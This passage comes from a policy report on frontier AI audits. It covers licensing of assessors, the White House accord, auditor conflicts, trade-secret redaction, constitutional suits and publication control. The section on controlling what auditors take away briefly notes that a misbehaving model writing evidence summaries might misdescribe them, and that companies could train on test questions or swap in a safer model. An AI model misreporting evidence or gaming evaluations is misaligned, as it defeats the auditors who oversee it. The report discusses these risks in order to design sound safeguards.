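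"Competence" is also hard to define because an audit needs more than one kind of expert. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and internal controls. A specialist in biological weapons tests may never have checked whether a company's records are complete, and an experienced accountant may not notice that a test is too easy.

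### Licensing the assessors

Under the July FRONTIER Act proposal, an auditor checking a large developer's compliance would have to show basic competence but would not need a licence, unlike the IVOs that would assess the very largest developers (Policy Gradients, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*).

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee IVOs. The Under Secretary would approve an IVO's methods before licensing it and could revoke the licence for poor work. Developers could choose among the licensed IVOs.

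Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the bill partly because IVOs would compete to improve their methods. It also welcomes the power to revoke a licence when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field". The risk of losing its licence would give an IVO a reason not to go easy on its client.

But competition among IVOs could also reward leniency. If two IVOs have approved methods and one is known to find fewer problems, developers have a reason to hire that one. The government might not discover the difference for years, because catastrophes are rare and a weak assessment may never be tested by one. It would learn sooner if it had a second team repeat a sample of each IVO's work, as in Gujarat.

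Revocation would also be a weak threat if there were only two or three IVOs. A regulator that closed one might leave several of the largest developers without an assessor, so it might tolerate poor work. The bill's annual report on the IVO market should at least show whether this problem is developing.

All this requires a capable regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to set up the office that would do the work. Officials would have to judge rival methods for assessing catastrophic risk, which is much harder than checking that an applicant has the right certificates. An understaffed office could delay the first licences or approve whatever methods applicants proposed.

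Anthropic's approach would avoid this bottleneck. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, under which evaluators would need no licence, according to TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Existing evaluators could start work at once, an advantage when so few organisations can do it. But the government would have no licence to take away from an evaluator that repeatedly missed serious problems. Anthropic would itself be evaluated, so it has an interest in who may do the work. Safety advocates called its bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

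### The White House accord

The most immediate demand for auditors comes from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The two-page document commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

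1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
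4. Independent directors form a committee that oversees this work. Both sets of auditors report to it, as do the staff who run the controls, and it makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The six companies will also hold regular meetings to work out shared safety standards. If they succeed, auditors will have common criteria, but the companies under audit will have written them.

The external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so this is closer to a compliance audit than an assessment of whether they are adequate. An auditor could confirm that a filter blocks everything the company designed it to block without asking whether the design leaves out something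 dangerous.

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to several dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House statement, which names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
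| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, convene its independent directors to review compliance |

The sequence of deadlines is awkward for the auditors. A company must hire an auditor a month before it needs the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. Its board committee may then review compliance before the auditor has found anything, because, as Stan points out, auditors have no deadline for finishing. The wording on the board meeting is also softer than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to" hold it.

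The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A company that misses a deadline therefore faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no penalty under the accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start, and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

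Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not specifying who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a large team for a year while another paid a consultant to review a few documents, and both would have kept their promise. After the hiring deadline, outsiders will be able to tell whether each company has an auditor, but to judge how much that auditor's opinion is worth, they would also need to know the scope of the audit, the fee and the auditor's other business with the company.

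### Too few auditors, with too many ties

Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will be drawing on a small pool of people. The shortage is worse for some parts of an audit than for others. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels:

| Level | What the auditor examines | Availability of skills | How quickly findings become outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, the quality of tests, and whether filters work | Needs scarce AI safety specialists | Quickly, as attackers find new methods |
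| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and the security of model weights | Existing IT and security auditors can do much of it | More slowly |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, how staff raise concerns, and what the board oversees | Established audit methods apply | Slowest |

An ordinary audit firm could therefore start on the governance and security work now and bring in specialists to test the models. But a company might hire only the firm and call the result a safety audit. Commercial evaluators have weaknesses too. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance. They omit, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its responses vary.

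The specialists tend to know the companies well. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too closely tied to the top developers. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, has drawn particular criticism. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to join METR.

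METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This answers part of the criticism. The free computing credits OpenAI supplied for the investigation are also quite different from a fee METR could keep. The family connection would still be a good reason to use a different investigator next time, whether or not it influenced this report.

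Critics have also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. An evaluator who believes AI could cause a catastrophe might judge a company too harshly, while one who hopes to work there might be too lenient. Concern about AI risk seems a weaker reason to disqualify an auditor than a financial interest, since auditors are supposed to look for danger and a second team can check their findings.

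AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. Excluding all of them would remove many of the people who know where to look for problems. Financial auditing uses narrower rules. For example, a US accounting firm generally cannot audit a public company for a year if someone from its audit team becomes the company's chief executive or chief financial officer. AI auditors could adopt similar waiting periods, disclose personal connections and keep people with a close conflict of interest off the audit.

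### Political pressure on government testers

Government testers would not depend on a client, but they answer to politicians. The Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

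An informal reporting line creates an opportunity to influence test results, though it does not prove that anyone has changed one. A president could press for a gentle assessment of a favoured company or, out of anger, a severe assessment of another. Outsiders would find it hard to detect either if the testers' work was secret. The administration also prefers to let AI companies police themselves, so its officials may not welcome results that support regulation.

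The SAFE AI Act would be especially vulnerable to this problem, because its evaluators would work for the government and their findings could stop a release. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the evaluators' director a fixed term and requiring a written record of any White House instruction. The president would have less direct control over private assessors under the FRONTIER Act, but the Under Secretary who licensed them would still be a political appointee.

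More government inspections do not guarantee better results either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled its inspection rate for some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers' explanation was that inspectors found more extreme violators when they chose the plants themselves. A small team of AI examiners might similarly do better if it can follow up suspicious reports instead of dividing its time equally among companies.

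### What internal audit can add

A company can also employ its own auditors. These internal auditors report directly to the board, so they do not need the approval of the managers they are checking. Listed companies and banks normally have them. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that frontier developers had this kind of company-wide assurance, as opposed to security certificates and tests of particular models.

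Internal auditors can work throughout the year and see material that a company would hesitate to give an outsider. According to figures Gomez and colleagues cite, a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so three could come out between an outside auditor's annual visits. Internal auditors could check each model before its release and see whether managers had fixed the problems from the previous one.

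A developer can hire internal auditors as employees, outsource the work or combine the two. Employees pose less security risk but have more reason to worry about upsetting their employer. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination in which a chief audit executive inside the company directs the work and brings in outside specialists. The executive can decide which specialists may see the most sensitive information.

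The EU's voluntary Code of Practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking whether their management of systemic risk is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose who does the checking. The White House accord's internal team and board committee could work similarly, if the team is separate from the staff who run the controls.

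Internal auditors report to a board that may share management's wish to release a model quickly. A founder who controls most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, can also replace the directors who receive the reports. Outsiders may never learn that the auditors raised an objection. Internal audit is therefore a poor substitute for an outside check, though it can make one much more effective. An outside auditor with access to the internal reports could pick several serious findings from the past year and ask for evidence that the company had fixed them.

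## Protecting trade secrets and other confidential information

An outside auditor who reads internal reports and tests unreleased models learns things that competitors and hackers would want to know, so companies want limits on what auditors and officials can see, keep and pass on. Some of these limits protect valuable work or public safety, while others mainly protect the company from embarrassment.

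### Five reasons for secrecy

Trade secrecy is the broadest legal ground for withholding information. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the usual test. The information must not be publicly known, it must have economic value for that reason, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret, such as using confidentiality agreements.

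Many kinds of information can pass this test. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular ability. Outside AI, companies have claimed trade secrecy for cigarette ingredients and workforce diversity data. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that specific details are easier to claim as trade secrets than general descriptions because competitors can copy them. For example, a company could probably protect the exact mixture of data in a training run, but probably not the fact that it filters its data.

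Companies have four other reasons for secrecy, and each justifies withholding information from different people.

| Interest | Example | From the public? | From an auditor? | From a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A training method | Yes | No, but limits on copying are reasonable | No, if the regulator can protect them |
| Security details | A wording that defeats a filter | Yes, at least until the company fixes the flaw | No, but few people need the details | No, though a summary is often enough |
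| Personal data | Users' conversations | Yes | Names, in most cases | Names, in most cases |
| National security | Tests that use classified facts about nuclear weapons | Yes | Only if the auditor lacks clearance | Only if the officials lack clearance |
| Reputation | A failed safety test | No | No | No |

A company that wants to keep a training method from its rivals can still show it to an auditor who promises not to pass it on. If trade secrecy justified refusing access altogether, the company could withhold almost anything from the auditor, including the model's weights.

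Auditors and investigators rarely need data that identifies users. An auditor checking whether a filter works needs the conversations but not the users' names. Even an investigator tracing one person across several accounts can usually work with code numbers instead of names.

None of the laws lets a company withhold information because it is embarrassing, but trade secret law is broad enough that a company can disguise that motive. A company that hides a failed test could argue that rivals would use the result in their sales pitches.

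### What a rival could learn

In Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*, David Robusto, a policy analyst who studied how seven AI models were documented, said that secrecy gives companies "a large competitive advantage." Records of failed experiments can be as useful to a rival as a successful method. At the chip price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $110 million, and a rival that knew which approach had failed could avoid paying for the same mistake.

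Evaluation results show where a model is weak. If an unpublished test found that a model completed 80% of accounting tasks but only 30% of legal ones, a rival could concentrate on selling to law firms. It could also learn from usage figures which groups of customers were growing fastest. Release plans are sensitive because a company that learned a competitor's model was coming out in May might cut its own safety tests short to release in April.

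Qualified auditors are so scarce that one firm may well work for several developers. One of its employees could leave files on an unprotected laptop or take a job with a rival developer. The firm could also pass on a secret without copying anything. If it saw an effective new test at one company and recommended it to the next, the second company would benefit from the first one's research. Separate teams for rival clients would reduce this risk, but a small evaluator may not have enough people. Complete separation would also make the auditors less useful, because they learn to recognise weak practice by comparing companies.

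Suing after a leak is an unreliable remedy. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. A company whose secret leaked through an auditor could find it just as hard to show how a rival learned it, so it has good reason to insist on precautions in advance.

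### Redaction

California, New York and Illinois let developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. In California, a developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the removed material for five years (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). New York and Illinois have the same conditions.

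Keeping the original gives companies some reason to be honest, because an investigator who obtains it can compare it with the published version. Until an investigator does so, readers have to trust the company's explanation.

Hattingh mainly criticized the 2025 state bills for letting companies redact genuine trade secrets even when the public needed the information to judge a model's safety. He imagined a company's new testing procedure that a competitor could reproduce from the basic idea alone. The company could lawfully redact the entire procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the tests were any good. He also objected that the bills provided no way to contest a redaction. Companies could therefore redact material that was only arguably a trade secret, since courts often settle that question only after a lawsuit.

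The New York bill that Hattingh examined would have let the Attorney General request the unredacted document. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, an amendment that aligned the act with California's became law in March 2026. The redaction clause in the New York State Assembly's amended text does not give the Attorney General this right.

In Illinois, the auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction rule, and sees the unredacted documents. Hattingh doubts that private auditors chosen by developers would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade secret claims. Auditors could still catch obvious abuses, such as a company citing national security to hide a missed deadline. But the company redacts the auditor's report after the audit, so nobody would check those redactions until the next annual audit.

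State officials are poorly placed to do it sooner, because the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text entitles the emergency management agency and the Attorney General only to the redacted audit report. The officials who enforce the law therefore get much the same access as the public, although they have a stronger reason to see the evidence and can keep it confidential.

The July version of the proposed FRONTIER Act, as posted on Rep. Trahan's website, would give the regulator more information. A developer that redacts a framework or transparency report would have to send the Under Secretary of Commerce the unredacted version. The bill contradicts itself on compliance audit reports, because its general rule on redactions would give the Under Secretary the full version, but the audit clause provides only for a redacted one. IVOs would send their full reports directly to the Under Secretary,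 who could also review any redaction that federal or participating state officials thought too broad.

The bill would also let companies redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms". This makes sense for the exact settings of a filter, which could help an attacker, but people read these documents largely to find out how a company prevents disasters. Unlike the state laws, the bill does not limit redactions in frameworks and transparency reports to what is necessary.

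Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception under which a company could not redact a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could challenge redactions after hearing the company's case. In his example, a company with a new test might have to explain what it measures and how well it works, but not publish the questions. The exception might weaken the incentive to invent better tests, since rivals could copy them more easily, but the public would benefit if more companies used a good test. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials challenge trade secret claims.

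Developers also hold other companies' secrets, but SB 53 lets them redact only their own trade secrets. Martinez (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements usually permit disclosures the law requires but may not cover details that a developer chose to include. A developer that described a supplier's security equipment in its framework could therefore breach its contract. It might argue that trade secret law requires it to redact the description, but it is unclear what justification would be enough.

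### Public records exemptions and need-to-know rules

Public records laws let anyone request documents that the government holds. Without an exemption, a developer's rivals could obtain its incident reports, so the state laws exempt several kinds of material.

| Material | California (in force) | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) | July FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Outside the exemption for IVO material |
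| Reports on risk from internal use | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Outside the exemption for IVO material |
| Reports from employees who raise concerns | Exempt | No provision | Exempt | No provision in the reporting rules |
| Unredacted audit or assessment reports | No audit duty | No audit duty | Exempt | Exempt if from an IVO |
| Auditors' working papers | No audit duty | No audit duty | Exempt | Exempt if they support an IVO's report |

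Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports might still qualify for the general federal exemption for confidential business information, but a company could not be certain of this in advance.

The state exemptions for incident reports are broader than they need to be to protect trade secrets. A report that consists of a date, a reason and a short description may contain no trade secret, yet the exemption covers the whole document. Journalists therefore cannot check whether a company gave the state the same account it gave its customers. Under a narrower exemption, the state would release the report with the sensitive passages removed, though officials would have to spend time deciding what to remove.

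States also limit which officials may read the material. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, restricts reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". Illinois has the same rule, while New York restricts these reports to authorised staff. The FRONTIER Act would extend the need-to-know rule to incident reports. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but they could also keep a report from a cybersecurity specialist in another office who might have recognised the attack from an earlier case.

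Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which is in force, binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their posts. These rules weaken any argument that a document is too secret to show the AI Office. But a provider can dispute whether a particular request is strictly necessary, and early deletion could leave a later inspector without earlier records for comparison.

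### Controlling what auditors take away

Audit laws can protect secrets by restricting how an auditor handles them. Each method makes the audit harder in some way.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Deliberate disclosure, because the company can sue | The auditor may be unable to warn others of a danger |
| On-site review | Theft of files from the auditor's own computers | Less time with the evidence, and the company can watch what the auditor reads |
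| Limits on notes and copies | Secrets leaving the building on paper or a laptop | Mistakes of memory, and no evidence to support a disputed finding |
| A small team for the most sensitive files | Secrets spreading through the audit firm | Fewer specialists can check the evidence |
| AI-written summaries | Auditors seeing the underlying secret | The summary may omit or misstate an important detail |
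| Secure computing | Auditors copying the weights, or the company learning the test questions | Unexpected findings are hard to follow up |

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose AI-written summaries for material too sensitive to share directly. If the company's own model writes the summaries, the auditor should compare a random sample with the originals, because a model that misbehaved might also misdescribe the evidence. Few of these precautions would be new to companies, which already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

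With secure computing, the auditor's test program runs on isolated hardware inside the company, and the auditor receives the results without being able to copy the model. The hardware can also hide the test questions from the company, so it cannot train the model to answer them. A dishonest company could still load a safer model than the one its customers use. The auditor can check for this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. This works only if the auditor can compare the fingerprint with one from the servers that customers use.

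### Illinois's protocols and FRONTIER's "narrowly tailored" rule

The Illinois act, whose audit duty begins in 2028, lets a developer restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The developer may impose these restrictions to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The act does not require them to be reasonable or to be the least restrictive that would work. The July FRONTIER Act would apply nearly the same wording to compliance audits.

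An IVO would have stronger protection. A developer could impose only reasonable restrictions "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit in its report.

Suppose a company bans all notes while an auditor reviews 300 records of release decisions. Illinois expressly allows limits on note-taking, so the auditor would have to argue that the ban prevented a proper audit. An IVO could object that a narrower rule would work as well, such as having a security officer check its notes for technical secrets before it left. The bill does not name anyone to settle the argument quickly, but the Under Secretary would at least read about the restriction in the report.

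The clause on IVOs also omits cybersecurity and national security as grounds for restricting access. A company could usually justify protecting its weights as trade secrets, but it would have a weaker basis for restricting access to classified test material. Congress could add those grounds and keep the requirement that restrictions be narrowly tailored.

The two laws also differ on retaining evidence. An IVO would have to keep its full report and the supporting materials for at least five years, so a developer could not reasonably forbid it from keeping them. In Illinois, the developer must keep the unredacted report but can stop the auditor from retaining the evidence behind it. If someone later questioned the auditor's finding, a second team might have to ask the company for the same records.

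Confidentiality also becomes a problem when an auditor finds something urgent. An IVO would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Illinois audit clause imposes no such duty, and a strict confidentiality agreement could leave an auditor unable to warn the state before the company released the report. Auditors in Illinois should insist on an exception that lets them report immediate danger.

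### The constitutional objections

A company can also argue that a disclosure law is unconstitutional. The main test of this argument is a dispute over California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. It applies to models released since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

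xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and then asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap, in a motion quoted by Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI also argued that the law is too vague, but its arguments about property and speech matter more for reporting duties and audits.

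The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI argues that publication would destroy the value of its secrets. To decide whether a law takes property, courts weigh the economic damage, the law's purpose and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested.

Two earlier cases show how important that expectation is. The US Environmental Protection Agency had promised to keep pesticide data from the chemical company Monsanto confidential. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that publishing this data would be a taking, but that publishing data Monsanto submitted after the law changed would not. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a state publish cigarette ingredients. Nobody had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court found that American legal tradition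 had led them to expect it.

SB 53 and New York's act are less vulnerable to this objection because they let companies redact trade secrets. Hattingh warns that the same exemption could make stronger laws harder to pass, because companies that had been free to redact any trade secret for years could argue that they had invested in the expectation of secrecy. A public-interest exception would be easier to defend if legislatures added it now.

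**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision, the government can generally require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants courts to confine this rule to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj notes that a ruling for xAI on this point would also call SB 53 and the New York act into question. Letting companies redact trade secrets would not resolve the problem, because the objection is to having to publish the rest.

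In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend AB 2013, California's AI training-data transparency law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its data or methods were unusually sensitive compared with those of its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their training-data summaries, which made it harder to argue that compliance must reveal valuable secrets.

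The ruling left open whether the law is constitutional. xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" (quoted in MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but not that it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

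Other cases in the same court suggest that the compelled speech argument is the more serious threat to laws on frontier models. In 2024 the court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. In November 2025 it suspended, pending appeal, a law on reporting climate-related financial risk but let a companion law on climate data proceed, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261*.

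A frontier AI framework contains facts, such as the date of a test, and statements that look more like opinions, such as the company's view of how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. A state therefore has a stronger case when it asks which tests a company ran and what the results were than when it asks the company to explain its attitude to risk. Confidential audits and confidential reports to regulators are also easier to defend against the property argument, because a secret keeps its commercial value if the recipient protects it.

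### Antitrust limits on sharing between companies

Competition law restricts what rival companies may tell one another. The US Sherman Act and the EU treaties forbid agreements that unduly restrict competition, and companies can coordinate more easily if they exchange prices or launch dates. An auditor shared by rivals could create the same problem by passing one client's plans to another.

Technical warnings between developers carry much less antitrust risk. If one developer tells another that a certain kind of request defeats its filters, both can fix the problem and go on competing. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

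An agreement to delay new models until they all pass a safety test is more likely to be unlawful, because it limits what customers can buy. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The six companies in the White House accord plan to meet to discuss shared standards. They should be able to discuss how to test a model, but they would need legal advice before agreeing on when to release one.

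Combining companies' data is a common way to make sharing safer, but it works poorly with so few frontier developers. Until 2023, US health care guidance protected some exchanges of price and cost data under certain conditions. An outside body had to collect the figures from at least five providers, the figures had to be more than three months old, and no provider could account for more than a quarter of any statistic. One AI developer could easily account for more than a quarter of all usage, and a warning about an attack would be of little use three months later.

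Companies that report incidents to a government regulator avoid most of the antitrust risk of sharing them directly with competitors, because they have not made an agreement with those competitors. The regulator can then warn other developers about a flaw without passing on release dates or prices. A narrow antitrust exemption for safety warnings, excluding information about prices, customers and release dates, would help companies contact one another directly in an emergency.

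### Does confidentiality make companies more candid?

The case for confidential reporting is that a company will admit more if its rivals and the press cannot read the admission. NASA's aviation reporting system offers some support for this, but confidentiality is only part of why pilots use it. NASA also cannot punish pilots, and it issues safety alerts based on their reports.

The state AI laws also keep reports confidential, but they don't protect the companies that file them from punishment. Other developers could learn some lessons from the states' anonymised annual summaries, but the states have no duty to warn them promptly. In Illinois, incident reports go straight to the Attorney General, so a company that fears a penalty more than bad publicity still has a reason to disclose as little as possible. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would address this fear more directly by restricting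 the use of reports against the company that files them.

Confidentiality also weakens a check on companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without audits, California must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The public records exemption makes media reports less useful, because reporters cannot see what a company told the state.

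Medical device reporting in the United States shows the risk of keeping incident reports from the public. The Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers file summaries of device problems that did not appear in its public database, mainly to reduce paperwork on well-known problems. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into this hidden system since 2016. In 2016 alone, the public database had 84 reports of problems with surgical staplers, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000. The manufacturers had told the regulator, but surgeons who searched the public database would have thought the staplers much safer than they were. The agency ended the programme in 2019 and released the data.

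It is too early to know whether confidentiality makes AI developers more candid. California's reporting duty is less than a year old, and because the reports are exempt from disclosure, outsiders cannot judge how candid developers are in them. An auditor could check by comparing a company's reports with its internal logs, but none of the three state laws requires this comparison.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candid reporting is strongest for technical details, such as how an attacker got in or which safeguard failed, since companies might otherwise leave them out. It is weaker for the fact that an incident happened and what kind it was. Rivals and attackers gain little from knowing that, while customers and other developers may need it to protect themselves.

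## Deciding which audit findings are published

An auditor can publish some findings without revealing any trade secrets. Whether those findings reach the public depends on who may edit, delay or block the report. In most current arrangements, the company under audit can do at least one of these.

### From draft to public report

The auditor first decides what to put in a draft. The company reads the draft, corrects errors and may argue about the wording. It then usually chooses which confidential passages to remove, and some contracts also require its approval of the final text. Either the auditor or the company then publishes the report.

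Evaluators may leave out a finding even at the first step, when they decide what to include in their report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It adds that its work relies on good relationships with the companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal practice, but an auditor that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to judge more claims weak.

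From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must post a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report on its website within 30 days, and send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI, an auditing research institute founded by Miles Brundage, supported the Illinois bill.

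The company therefore can't suppress a report because it dislikes the conclusion, though it still chooses the redactions.

Under the proposed July FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its assessment to the Under Secretary of Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company could not remove anything before the government read it. The public would benefit less because it could not request the full report.

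### What evaluators' contracts allow

Until these laws apply, contracts determine what evaluators may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one extract, a tester may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI reviews and approves it in writing. The tester's results are also confidential if they come from a model OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. If OpenAI kept a model in-house because it was too dangerous to release, the tester would still need permission to publish evidence of the danger.

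OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several, including METR's report on GPT-5. According to Lucas Sato of METR, that report left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, but none of this affected the conclusions. OpenAI seems to have used its power lightly in this case, but the published contract terms would let it refuse approval.

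METR negotiated better terms for its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. None of the four could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company had approved information for the report, it could also leave the pilot without readers knowing, even after seeing a damaging private assessment.

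Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face investigation, and that the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented. The investigators said that, apart from exclusions they had identified, the report omitted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot see where wording has been softened, as they can with a marked redaction. Publishing the company's comments beside the report would let them judge such changes.

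Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to ask whether it had denied the investigators any information they requested. He argued in the letter that the case shows the need for mandatory independent audits, which his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

### The negotiations over embedded evaluators

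In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later.

The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, set out in an open letter on 18 September. The Forum wants evaluators to be free to publish their results, have access to the company's board and be safe from retaliation. It also wants them to have the same access to systems and data as the company's own assessors, and wants each company to admit evaluators with different specialities. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey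 Hinton and Stuart Russell.

Access to the board is useful even to an evaluator who is free to publish. Some findings, such as an unfixed security flaw, have to stay secret, but the evaluator can still report them to the board, which has the power to overrule management.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Possible precautions included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

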